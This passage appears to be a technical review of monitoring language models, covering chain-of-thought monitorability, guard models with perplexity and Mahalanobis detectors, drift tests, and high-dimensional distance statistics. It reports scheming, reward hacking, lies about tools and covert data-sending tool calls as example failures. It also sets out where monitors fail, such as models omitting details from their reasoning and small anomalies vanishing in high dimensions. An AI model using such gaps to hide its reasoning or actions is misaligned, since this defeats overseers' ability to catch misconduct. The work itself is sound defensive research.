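Visible reasoning could solve both problems, since the model writes it before acting and it may describe the process. The agent that cheats on its tests might write down its plan. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that developers have a chance to look for an intent to misbehave when models reason in human language. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading the reasoning can be far more effective than reading only actions and final outputs. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI already monitors reasoning to detect *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored.

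Korbak and colleagues also warned that this chance may be fragile. Reasoning is most useful to a monitor when the model must write out its working to do something difficult and has little control over what that working reveals. If a model can plan an attack without writing anything down, the monitor has nothing to read, and if it can leave out chosen details, the plan may look harmless to the monitor.

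In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported the encouraging finding that frontier models were bad at shaping their reasoning on request. The outlook was worse by November, when OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models get better at reasoning without writing out their steps as their pre-training improves, measured by how well they predict text. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also give them more control over what they write. Both abilities only imperfectly predict how well a monitor will work, but OpenAI concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

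AISI found both trends in its own tests of frontier models the following month. Recent models solved harder problems without visible working and were better at omitting details when told to, though 凤凰网 reports that they still struggled to do this over very long stretches of reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's article, that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they had expected.

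These findings cast more doubt on reasoning that looks innocent than on reasoning that reveals a harmful plan. If a model writes that it plans to disable a safeguard, an operator has good reason to stop it, even if the model could have hidden the plan. Innocent-looking reasoning is weaker evidence that a model is safe, and it gets weaker as models rely less on written steps and get better at controlling what they write.

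Developers may be able to reverse some of this decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. The reward uses no monitor, so the training doesn't directly teach the model to satisfy one. It made reasoning easier to monitor in all three models whose reasoning the team had deliberately degraded, for example by compressing it or training it to get past a monitor. In models that hadn't been degraded, it also helped monitors predict unsafe responses. But reasoning can be informative about an output without giving the motive for it. A plan to insert a particular line of code predicts that line perfectly, even if the model never writes that the line is a back door.

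## How well each space reveals a shift

Rabanser and colleagues could rank representations of images because they tested them all on the same shifts. For language models, most results for text statistics, guard models, activations and outputs come from different conversations, so detection rates can't be compared across studies. But a few recent studies do test two or more representations on the same text.

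### Single conversations: the MOOD benchmark

To test how a guard model handles a failure that was not in its training data, researchers have to know what that data contained. Developers train most guards on huge safety datasets and would add any newly discovered failure to the next version. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guards on a deliberately narrow set of 85,164 conversations. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, a public collection of requests to AI assistants. One language model wrote responses with a chosen level of harmful intent, and another judged how harmful they actually were.

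Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), then tests monitors on seven kinds of failure missing from that training set. Four involve unfamiliar prompts:

- jailbreaks
- lies about tools that failed or don't exist
- hidden tool calls, as when an assistant checks whether 17 is prime and also emails the user's data to someone
- code with security holes

The other three pair familiar prompts with unfamiliar responses. In one, the assistant reveals a hidden harmful aim in its visible reasoning (scheming). In another, it flatters the user extravagantly, and in the third, it gives advice meant to control the user.

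To check for leaks, the team had a language model search a sample of the guard's training data for each failure. It flagged attempts to control the user in 7.8% of conversations and each of the other failures in less than 3%. The team attributes most of these matches to the judging model's mistakes. Conversation lengths and reading levels overlapped heavily with those in the training data, so the simplest text statistics would have revealed little.

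The table shows recall for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, with thresholds set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The perplexity detector is a copy of the same model fine-tuned on the safe training conversations. The Mahalanobis detector uses the guard's embeddings.

| Failure | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
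| Lies about tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Average of all eight rows | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
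| Average without the familiar ones | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Feng and colleagues report the averages in the second-to-last row, which include the familiar unsafe conversations. Leaving these conversations out lowers every average by about seven points but increases the gain from adding both detectors, from 6.9 points to 7.9.

Perplexity helped most where unusual wording ran through the whole response, as in extreme flattery. Mahalanobis distance did better on jailbreaks and was the only detector that raised recall on the two tool failures, hidden tool calls and lies about tools. Even with it, the monitor missed more than 90% of the hidden calls and about 97% of the lies.

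A detector can also make a monitor worse, because of how the team combined the scores:

S = G + λA,

where G is the guard's raw score and A is the anomaly score. They chose the largest λ that didn't reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, then reset the threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe ones. Some safe conversations have high perplexity, so adding perplexity raises the threshold, and a harmful conversation with ordinary perplexity may no longer reach it. This is probably why recall on hidden tool calls fell from 2.8% to 0.1%.

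The benchmark therefore measures what each detector adds to a guard, and the team doesn't report results for either detector alone. The harmless Swahili conversations come closest to a direct test of novelty. The monitor flagged nearly all of them when it used Mahalanobis distance, but only about a tenth when it used perplexity. Guard embeddings therefore seem much better at revealing this new language, although both results also depend on λ.

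### How far the MOOD results stretch

The gains shrink at stricter thresholds. When Feng and colleagues let the monitor flag 2% of familiar safe conversations, Mahalanobis distance raised average recall from 44.1% to 56.3%. At 0.5%, it raised recall only from 33.7% to 34.9%, and perplexity raised it slightly more, to 36.0%. These figures come from a separate analysis, whose results at 1% differ slightly from the main ones. The test set has 2,160 familiar safe conversations, so about 11 of them determine the 0.5% threshold, and the recall figures there are imprecise. Still, a deployed monitor needs a false alarm rate much lower than 0.5%, and nothing in the benchmark suggests that the detectors would help much at such a rate.

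Labelled examples of a related failure improved detection of tool failures more than either detector did. When Feng and colleagues added hidden tool calls to the guard's training data, recall on lies about tools rose from 0.6% to 28.4%. They then tested whether training on a variety of failures helps a guard generalise. For each failure, they trained one guard on the other six and compared it with a set of six guards, each trained on one of those six. The set caught a conversation if any of its guards flagged it. The single guard did much better on scheming (81.6% against 58.4%) and hidden tool calls (40.7% against 23.5%), but no better on extreme flattery and worse on jailbreaks. They conclude that variety helps only with some failures.

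That comparison is unfair to the single guard. Each of the six separate guards is allowed a 1% false alarm rate, so together they could flag up to 6% of safe conversations. At equal false alarm rates, the single guard might look considerably better. Insecure code would probably remain a problem, though, since the single guard caught only 1.9% of it.

The choice of vector also mattered. Feng and colleagues tried averaging the vectors of all tokens, taking the largest value of each coordinate, and using only the last token's vector. With the guard's vectors, these gave average recalls of 39.3%, 40.6% and 44.8%. With a pre-trained model's vectors, all three gave between 39.3% and 40.0%, while the guard alone reached 38.8%. The guard's advantage as a source of vectors comes almost entirely from the last token. Every vector came from the end of the network, so the experiment can't show whether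 a middle layer would preserve more of the distinctions that training erases.

They repeated the main test with six models:

| Base model | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 29.3% | 32.1% | 34.1% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.0% | 35.4% | 38.4% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 36.0% | 41.4% | 43.6% | 43.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.5% | 34.6% | 32.9% | 34.8% |
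| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 40.4% | 40.6% | 43.0% | 40.8% |

The smallest Qwen guard with both detectors slightly outperformed a guard about 20 times its size without them. It caught more scheming (43.3% against 24.8%) but fewer attempts to control the user (74.2% against 86.3%). Performance rose steadily with size for Qwen, but the combined Gemma monitors got worse between 9 and 27 billion parameters. Feng and colleagues used the same training settings for every size and suspect that these didn't suit the largest model. They expect much larger production guards to do better still, but the evidence for this comes mainly from Qwen.

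Another benchmark reverses the ranking of the two detectors. *AP-OOD* (2026) compares them on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on the Pile, a broad collection of text. Perplexity averaged an AUROC of 77.6% across five kinds of unfamiliar text, while Mahalanobis distance on the model's internal vectors averaged 67.8%. On posts from the forum 4chan, the figures were 65.1% and 35.3%, so Mahalanobis distance tended to rate those posts as more normal than the training data. The paper's own detector, which uses attention to pool the model's internal vectors, averaged 86.7%. So a poor result in one space can come from the detector rather than the space, and neither perplexity nor Mahalanobis distance is reliably the better choice.

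### Windows of traffic: scores and embeddings

Leong studied windows of traffic with four safety classifiers. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation have 86 million parameters each, Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion, and ShieldGemma has 9 billion. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts and continued with 300 of a new kind. Leong used a KS test to compare the latest 100 or 200 guard scores with the first 100 or 200. Leong ran every combination of four classifiers, five kinds of new prompt and two window sizes 20 times, for a total of 800 runs.

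He counted a run as a success only if the first alarm came after the change and a matching stream with no change stayed quiet. By that measure, the test succeeded in 86.8% of runs. The other 106 runs failed because of false alarms, since all 800 streams with a change eventually set off an alarm. In 68 of the failed runs the alarm came before the change, and in 45 the unchanged stream set one off (seven runs had both problems).

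The average number of new prompts before a valid alarm varied widely:

| New prompts | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased harmful requests | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
| Singlish (Singapore's colloquial English) | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
| Harmful requests within long texts | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
| Jailbreaks from public collections | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
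| Harmful requests with GCG strings | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

The arithmetic of the KS statistic accounts for much of this. Let G be the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of old and new scores. Once k new prompts have entered a window of w, the gap for that window is about (k/w)G, so the test reaches a threshold τ after roughly

k = wτ/G

new prompts. In one of Leong's tests on DeBERTa, the window was 100 and the threshold was 0.292. If new and old scores don't overlap at all, G is 1 and the alarm comes after about 29 prompts. If they overlap enough to reduce G to 0.4, it takes about 73. Long delays for Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma on paraphrases and Singlish are what one would expect if many of those prompts got scores that harmless prompts also get.

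By the same formula, if only a share s of new prompts is unusual, the gap in a full window is about sG. With a threshold of 0.292, the test should struggle when s is below 30%, even if G is 1. When Leong gradually raised the share of paraphrased requests to 30%, the test detected the shift in 4 of 10 streams. He then used 500 reference scores instead of 100, which lowered the threshold to 0.187, and the test detected it in all 10. An operator can therefore make the test much more sensitive by storing more normal scores.

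A detector that accumulates evidence can find smaller changes. In a simulation, the KS test detected at least 80% of shifts only once 20% of traffic had changed. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) detector, which keeps a running total of deviations from normal, needed only 4% but took about 930 prompts to raise the alarm.

Leong's MMD test on the classifiers' embeddings detected all 120 shifted streams, always after exactly 100 new prompts. The KS delays in the table are shorter because of how the tests were set up. The MMD program started at the change and collected 100 new prompts before running its first test, so it couldn't have raised an alarm sooner. The KS window already held old scores, so the KS test could raise an alarm when the first few dozen new ones arrived.

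Their false alarm rates aren't comparable either. Leong counted KS alarms over whole streams of 500 harmless prompts and found rates from 2.0% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa. He counted MMD alarms over single windows, so each trial had only one chance to produce a false alarm. DeBERTa's MMD rate of 3.3% comes from one alarm in 30 windows.

These shifts also weren't much like ordinary drift, since most of the new prompts were harmful and any working classifier would score them higher. Of the paraphrases that Leong checked, 14% to 20% were refusals by the model asked to write them. The program cut the long texts to their first 1,000 characters, which left 200 of the 300 with only harmless filler. The test still detected the long texts quickly, so unfamiliar but harmless text can probably shift the scores too.

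### Activations and outputs on the same stream

*SHIFT-JEV* compares activations and outputs, the two representations that Leong's experiment leaves out. Its models choose from a list of options, such as possible topics for a news article. Each test stream has 200 familiar items followed by 200 in which some or all come from a new source. One detector measures the distance from each item's final-layer activations to its nearest neighbours in a reference set. A second uses the largest option probability, and a third uses the entropy. All three accumulate their signals with CUSUM. A fourth detector counts how often the model chose each option in the last 50 items and compares the counts with normal frequencies.

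These are the shares of shifts that each detector found with Qwen3-4B when all the later items were new:

| Signal | New subject | Requests outside the options | Changed mix of classes | Altered list of options | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between activations | 98% | 98% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Largest probability | 97% | 94% | 0% | 8% | 5% |
| Entropy | 6% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 4% |
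| Chosen options | 94% | 98% | 99% | 64% | 10% |

Activations score zero when the mix of news topics changes because each article still resembles articles in the reference set and its distance stays small. But articles on different topics probably have different activations, so a test that compares all the vectors together, such as MMD, might well detect that one region had become more crowded. Liu and colleagues used MMD against model extraction for this reason. The other zero occurs because the detector reads only the activations for the item's text, not the list of options.

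Counting the chosen options detected every kind of shift, but raised false alarms at twice the intended rate. It was the only method that detected a change in the mix of classes, which took about 36 items. This agrees with the theory of black-box shift detection. The method needs a fixed list of answers, which an open-ended assistant doesn't have. An operator could sort the assistant's replies into categories and count those, but the result would depend on the categories.

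### What an alarm is worth

A monitor that flags everything new will flag a lot of harmless traffic. Suppose a service handles a million safe conversations a day and 2% of them are suddenly in Swahili. At the rates Feng and colleagues measured, the guard with Mahalanobis distance would flag 19,680 of the Swahili conversations and about 9,800 of the rest, so two thirds of the false alarms would come from the Swahili conversations.

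A simple calculation shows how adding just 20 Swahili conversations to the reference data could cut the share flagged from 98.4% to 7.6%. Suppose the N original reference conversations have a mean of 0 along some direction and hardly vary along it, while Swahili conversations all lie at a distance a. After the operator adds m of them, the variance along that direction is at least

mNa² / (N + m)²,

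and each Swahili conversation is Na/(N + m) from the new mean. Squaring that gap and dividing by the variance gives at most N/m, no matter how large a is. With 40,000 original conversations and 20 new ones, the direction can contribute at most 2,000 to the squared Mahalanobis distance. Feng and colleagues give typical distances of 50 to 100, or 2,500 to 10,000 when squared, so a contribution of that size needn't stand out. Real Swahili conversations surely differ from English ones in more than one direction, but the same limit applies to each.

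This repair could make harmful conversations in Swahili harder to detect. They would lie in much the same direction, so the 20 examples would make them look more familiar too. The monitor would then depend on a guard trained almost entirely on English. Average recall stayed at 44.8% after the repair, but none of the seven failure sets is in Swahili, so that figure doesn't show whether recall fell for harmful Swahili conversations.

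Window tests also raise more false alarms when harmless prompts are varied. Leong collected 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources, including creative writing, computer code and multi-turn conversations. On this mixture, the KS test's false alarm rate with DeBERTa rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the threshold on a representative sample lowered it to 2.6%. The rate could be higher on real traffic, because Leong had already removed every prompt that DeBERTa scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative writing. It's also unclear whether CUSUM, the more sensitive detector in his simulation, works on mixed traffic. Its false alarm rate was 100% in one run and 6.6% in another run of nominally the same experiment.

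A monitor may correctly detect a shift that does no harm. A review of the field, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), concludes that existing methods are better at finding visible changes than at showing whether those changes do damage. The experiments in *SHIFT-JEV* support this. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B was right on 91.1% of familiar items, 92.3% of news articles with a moderately skewed mix of topics, and 55.4% of banking requests. All three detectors that worked on new subjects would correctly flag the banking requests as new, but the test of chosen options would also flag the skewed news, even though accuracy hadn't fallen.

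The distance between activations alone barely predicted which answers were wrong. AUROC was 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50 for Qwen3-4B, about what guessing would give. Some distant items were easy, and the models gave confident wrong answers to some questions that resembled the familiar data. An operator can therefore use distance to decide when to investigate, but not which answers to trust.

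A monitor can instead estimate quality directly. In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) turn the entropy of the next-token probabilities over a response into a short vector. They train a small classifier to predict the response's quality from that vector, then average the predictions for each category of conversation. For several models, the averages closely followed scores from a language model acting as judge, with a correlation of up to 0.91, and nearly always identified the worst categories. For other models the method didn't work well. An operator would have to check it against a judge's scores before relying on it, and might have to repeat the check when the traffic changes. But learning that answers about tax have probably got worse is much more useful than learning that people are asking about tax.

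### No test of all four

No published study appears to test text statistics, guard embeddings, policy activations and outputs on the same conversations. *TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) comes close in one respect, because its monitor for small devices combines two statistics of the input, three of the activations and three of the output probabilities. It raises a flag if any of the eight leaves its normal range. But it monitors a small image classifier and has no guard model, and the paper doesn't report separate results for each representation.

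The few figures given for single statistics don't produce a ranking. Thresholds were set to flag 1% of normal images. The spread of pixel values alone caught 82.4% of images with severely altered contrast, compared with 76.2% for the full monitor. This is unsurprising, since changing the contrast changes the spread of pixel values. On photographs of house numbers, which the classifier had never seen, output entropy had a respectable AUROC of 0.836 but caught only 2.8%, compared with 13.6% for the full monitor.

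Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, compare activations with guard models on the same responses from Qwen2.5-32B, but they test for harm, not for shift. They trained four probes and a 7-billion-parameter text classifier on the same labelled conversations. On complete responses, the text classifier had an AUROC of 0.995 and the best probe had 0.982. The difference was clearer at thresholds meant to flag 1% of safe responses. The text classifier and a probe that used a rolling average both caught 92.8% of harmful responses, but the classifier flagged 0.2% of safe ones and the probe flagged 6.8%.

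The order reversed when the monitors had to judge responses as the policy model wrote them. The same probe caught 91.3% of harmful responses and raised false alarms on 1.7% of safe ones, compared with 57.5% and 16.3% for the text classifier. Qwen3Guard's streaming version, built for this task, caught 94.8% with false alarms on 5.8%. The representation that looks best can therefore depend on when the monitor has to decide, even when the policy model and responses are the same.

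| Study | Text or input statistics | Guard model | Policy activations | Policy outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Perplexity | Scores and embeddings | None | None |
| Leong | None | Scores and embeddings | None | None |
| *AP-OOD* | Perplexity | None | Internal vectors | None |
| *SHIFT-JEV* | None | None | Distances | Probabilities and chosen options |
| Guan and colleagues | None | Scores | Probes | None |
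| Sateesan and Dushku | Image statistics | None | Summary statistics | Class probabilities |

The MOOD conversations could support most of the missing comparison. A researcher could run them through one policy model, save its activations, and fit the same detector, with the same threshold rule, to those activations and to the guard's embeddings. Outputs would be harder to include because the policy model would have to write its own responses, and it might not fail on the same prompts. If it only reads a harmful response written by another model, its next-token probabilities reflect how it reacts to that text, not how it behaves when it fails.

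## How dimensionality affects distances and density estimates

Guard embeddings and activations usually have thousands of coordinates, while monitors on text statistics or outputs often track only a few numbers. Feng and colleagues' monitor, using a Mahalanobis detector on guard embeddings, flagged nearly every harmless Swahili conversation but only 2.7% of lies about tools. The number of coordinates may be part of the reason, because a distance over thousands of coordinates changes a lot when most of them shift but very little when only one does.

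### How a small anomaly disappears

Suppose the embeddings of normal conversations follow a Gaussian distribution with D coordinates. By rotating the axes and dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, an operator gets D independent coordinates z₁ to z_D, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then

d² = z₁² + z₂² + … + z_D².

Each square has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so d² has a mean of D and a standard deviation of √(2D).

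Suppose a harmful conversation lies 5 standard deviations from the mean along one axis and is otherwise ordinary. This adds 25 to d² on average, however many coordinates there are. With 32 coordinates, the standard deviation of d² is 8, so the increase is 3.1 standard deviations. With 4,096 coordinates, the standard deviation is 90.5, so the increase is only 0.28 standard deviations.

A probe trained on labelled examples can learn which axis matters. Its score along that axis has a standard deviation of 1 and shifts by 5 for harmful conversations, regardless of the number of coordinates. The table shows how many of these harmful conversations each method would catch with a threshold that flags 1% of normal ones.

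| Coordinates | Increase in d², in standard deviations | Caught by Mahalanobis distance | Caught by a probe on the right axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3.1 | 58% | 99.6% |
| 1,024 | 0.55 | 4% | 99.6% |
| 4,096 | 0.28 | 2% | 99.6% |

This is why trained probes and anomaly detectors can behave very differently on the same activations. With 4,096 coordinates, the anomaly detector does little better than flagging conversations at random. The anomaly would have to lie 16.8 standard deviations from the mean to stand out as much as it does with 32 coordinates.

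The detector outperforms a single-axis probe when a change is spread across many axes. If a conversation moves by half a standard deviation along each of 4,096 axes, d² rises by 1,024, or about 11 standard deviations. A probe on any one of those axes would catch only about 3% of these conversations. A change of language plausibly affects many axes, while a lie about one failed function call may affect very few.

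An operator without labels could instead flag a conversation when any single coordinate is extreme. With 4,096 independent coordinates, a threshold of 4.71 standard deviations flags 1% of normal conversations and catches 61% of conversations displaced by 5 standard deviations along one axis. But this only works if the anomaly lines up with one of the operator's chosen axes. If the same displacement is spread evenly over all the axes, each coordinate moves by only 0.08 standard deviations.

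Small anomalies are probably even harder to find in real embeddings than in Gaussian data. For Gaussian data with thousands of coordinates, the unsquared distance d has a standard deviation of only about 0.7. Feng and colleagues give typical distances of 50 to 100. This range is far wider, so a threshold has to allow for much more ordinary variation.

Detectors that measure distances to stored examples have a related problem, *distance concentration*. In the standardised coordinates above, the squared Euclidean distance between two random points has a mean of 2D and a standard deviation of √(8D), which is 25% of the mean with 32 coordinates and 2.2% with 4,096. With 4,096 coordinates, the nearest stored conversation is therefore hardly nearer than the farthest. Distances between real activations can't all be this uniform, since the nearest-neighbour detector in *SHIFT-JEV* found 98% of changes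 of subject.

### Estimating the covariance

These calculations assume that the operator knows the true mean μ and covariance Σ, but in practice the operator estimates them from n normal conversations. Once the operator subtracts the estimated mean, the data vary in at most n − 1 independent directions. If n is no larger than D, the sample covariance S therefore has zero variance in at least one direction. This makes S *singular*, meaning that it has no inverse, so the operator can't apply the Mahalanobis formula, which uses the inverse.

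In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) found an extreme case with LLaMA 7B. They fine-tuned the model to classify text and gave the detectors the same small number of examples per class. With one example per class, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.5 on all four datasets, no better than guessing. A single example is its own class mean, so there is no variation within the class from which to estimate a covariance. Cosine distance, which compares the directions of vectors and needs no covariance, scored between 0.905 and 0.991. With the full datasets, the two methods performed about equally well.

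Mahalanobis distance detected unfamiliar texts with an AUROC of 0.992 even with only ten examples for each of 20 newsgroup topics. LLaMA 7B's vectors have 4,096 coordinates, so a covariance matrix estimated from 200 examples is singular. The team must have worked around this, probably with a pseudo-inverse, which ignores directions with no measured variance. The unfamiliar texts came from very different sources, such as film reviews and factual questions, and a crude estimate can be enough to detect a change that large.

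They attribute the success of cosine distance to *isotropy*, meaning that embeddings point in many directions instead of crowding into a narrow cone. The average cosine similarity between sentences was 0.47 to 0.55 for LLaMA 7B and about 0.999 for RoBERTa, an older and smaller model. LLaMA's embeddings are less crowded than RoBERTa's but not fully isotropic, since perfectly isotropic embeddings would average close to zero.

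When n is only slightly larger than D, S has an inverse, but that inverse is too large on average. For Gaussian data with n > D + 2,

E[S⁻¹] = (n − 1) / (n − D − 2) × Σ⁻¹.

With 5,000 conversations and 4,096 coordinates, the factor is 4,999 / 902, or about 5.5. New normal conversations then have an average squared distance of about 22,700 instead of 4,096. The 5,000 conversations used for the fit still average about 4,095, so a threshold based on them would flag nearly every new conversation.

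Setting the threshold on held-out conversations doesn't solve the problem, because the error differs between directions. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the sample covariance of many independent coordinates, the estimated variances would range from about 0.009 to 3.6. The detector would give some directions about 400 times as much weight as others because of sampling error alone. The anomaly at 5 standard deviations would raise the distance by only about 0.12 standard deviations, down from 0.28. With 40,000 conversations, the estimated inverse covariance is only 1.11 times too large on average, and the anomaly raises the distance by 0.26 standard deviations. More data removes most of the estimation error, but a small anomaly is still very hard to detect.

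### Shrinkage, PCA and intrinsic dimension

*Shrinkage* makes the estimate more stable by mixing the sample covariance with a much simpler matrix:

Σ̂ = (1 − α) S + α τ I,

where τ is the average variance, I is the identity matrix and α is between 0 and 1. Every direction now has a variance of at least ατ, so the matrix always has an inverse. In the example with 5,000 conversations, α = 0.1 would reduce the ratio between the largest and smallest estimated variances from about 400 to about 31.

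But shrinkage can also hide an anomaly in a direction where normal conversations vary very little. Suppose the average variance is 1 and the true variance in one direction is 0.001. A displacement of 5 standard deviations in that direction adds 25 to d² without shrinkage. With α = 0.1, it adds only about 0.25, because the detector uses a variance of about 0.1. An operator should therefore choose α by testing on anomalies, but a value that works for known anomalies may hide an unknown one.

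*Principal component analysis* (PCA) reduces the number of coordinates by keeping only the directions in which normal data vary most. If an operator keeps 32 of 4,096 directions and the anomaly lies along one of them, its effect on d² rises from 0.28 to 3.1 standard deviations. The covariance also becomes easy to estimate, because 5,000 conversations are plenty for 32 coordinates.

However large an anomaly is, though, it adds nothing to the distance if it lies in one of the 4,064 discarded directions. PCA ranks directions by how much normal conversations vary along them, which needn't have anything to do with safety. A new kind of harm could easily lie in a direction along which normal conversations vary little. The calculation of how 20 Swahili examples affect a detector relied on such a direction, which PCA fitted to the original conversations would have discarded. An operator can reduce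 this risk by also monitoring the squared length of the discarded part, which can reveal that something is unusual but not what it is.

The number of dimensions in which the data really vary is called their *intrinsic dimension*, and it can be much smaller than D. One simple measure is the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²),

where λ₁ to λ_D are the variances along the principal components. If 32 of them have variance 1 and the other 4,064 have variance 0.001, the ratio is about 41. In a Gaussian with these variances, the standard deviation of the squared Euclidean distance between two points is 22% of the mean, close to the figure for 32 equal coordinates. Nearest-neighbour detectors can therefore work well on long vectors if the data have a low intrinsic dimension.

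Mahalanobis distance doesn't automatically benefit from low intrinsic dimension. It divides the squared deviation along each direction by that direction's variance, so the 4,064 quiet directions count as much as the 32 active ones, and d² still averages 4,096. To benefit, the operator has to remove the quiet directions or reduce their weight, which again risks losing the direction that matters.

### What averaging over tokens loses

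A conversation has a vector for every token, and a detector that averages them can dilute an anomaly before it computes any distance. Suppose that in a 500-token conversation, 10 tokens are each 5 standard deviations from the mean along one axis. If the tokens vary independently, the average moves by 2.2 of its own standard deviations. That adds 5 to d², which is about 0.06 of the standard deviation of d² when there are 4,096 coordinates.

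Averaging can also hide differences that involve every token. In a toy example from *AP-OOD*, each normal sequence has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each unfamiliar sequence has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of sequence average to roughly (0, 0), so no detector that uses only the average can separate them, even though any single token is enough to tell them apart.

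The paper's remedy starts by rewriting the squared Mahalanobis distance as a sum over D directions:

d² = Σⱼ (wⱼ · z̄ − wⱼ · μ)²,

where z̄ is the average token vector and the vectors wⱼ satisfy Σⱼ wⱼwⱼᵀ = Σ⁻¹. It then replaces the plain average with a separate weighted average for each direction. The weights are those of an attention probe, with β wⱼ in place of the learned vector q, and the number β controls how unequal they are. The method computes μ for each direction in the same way, from the tokens of all the normal texts. Unlike an attention probe, it trains only on normal text. Training adjusts the directions to keep normal sequences close to μ, and a second term stops the wⱼ from shrinking to zero. With β = 0, every token gets the same weight, and with D directions the method reduces to ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

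These results are averaged over three models and use the vectors for the input text. The last two columns give the share of unfamiliar texts each method missed when its threshold flagged 5% of normal texts.

| Model | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, *AP-OOD* | Missed, Mahalanobis | Missed, *AP-OOD* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser of BBC articles | 0.884 | 0.989 | 39.7% | 4.7% |
| English–French translator | 0.710 | 0.748 | 80.5% | 75.3% |
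| Pythia-160M | 0.678 | 0.867 | 76.1% | 55.8% |

For the summariser, the largest gain was on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, where the share missed fell from 92.2% to 12.9%. A separate test supports the claim that averaging was the problem. When the team set β to 0 and kept the rest of the method, the summariser's average AUROC was 0.841, compared with 0.990 at β = 0.25.

The translator's results show that better pooling isn't always enough. A high AUROC can also be misleading. On 4chan posts, the new method reached an AUROC of 0.880 with Pythia but missed 88.3% of the posts at the 5% threshold, while perplexity missed 72.7%. For the main summariser tests, the team also used unfamiliar text to tune the method, choosing β and the number of directions by how well each version detected a set of general web pages.

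Using only the last token's vector also avoids averaging, and it worked best with Feng and colleagues' guard. It may work less well with a policy model, where that vector is mainly used to predict the next token.

### Why low density is not the same as anomaly

A Gaussian may fit real embeddings poorly, so an operator might train a more flexible model to estimate their density and flag low-density points. But even a perfect estimate wouldn't determine which points are anomalies, because density depends on the coordinates.

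A number x drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has density 1 everywhere, so no value looks more normal than another. If we record y = x² instead, we lose no information, since √y recovers x. But the density of y is 1 / (2√y), because squaring crowds small values together and spreads large ones apart. Recording 1 − (1 − x)² does the opposite.

| Value of x | Density of x | Density of x² | Density of 1 − (1 − x)² |
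|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 5.00 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.56 | 5.00 |

A detector that flags low density would prefer to flag 0.9 in one set of coordinates and 0.1 in the other, although both contain exactly the same information. In general, if y = f(x) and f is invertible and smooth, then

p(y) = p(x) / |f′(x)|.

With several coordinates, the determinant of the matrix of derivatives replaces f′(x).

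Le Lan and Dinh (2020) prove in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that, under mild conditions, an invertible change to a single coordinate can give every point almost any chosen density. With two or more coordinates, an invertible change can also swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution the same. So even if embeddings follow a standard Gaussian, anomalies need not lie in its tails.

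Their example with coloured pixels needs no artificial change of coordinates. Nearly all the pixels are close to black, and about one in 1,000 is white. The near-black pixels are spread over a range of colours 1,000 times as large as the white ones, so the two groups have the same density. A detector that flags low density would ignore the white pixels, which stand out to the eye, and flag a few dark grey ones that look almost black. (The paper gives the white share as 1001⁻³, but the densities match only if it is 1/1001.)

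Rotating or rescaling the whole space multiplies every density by the same factor, so the ranking of conversations stays the same. Mahalanobis distance stays the same under any invertible linear map, once the operator refits it. But the layers of a policy model are non-linear, so detectors at two layers can rank the same conversations differently, even if both layers contain the same information and both density estimates are perfect.

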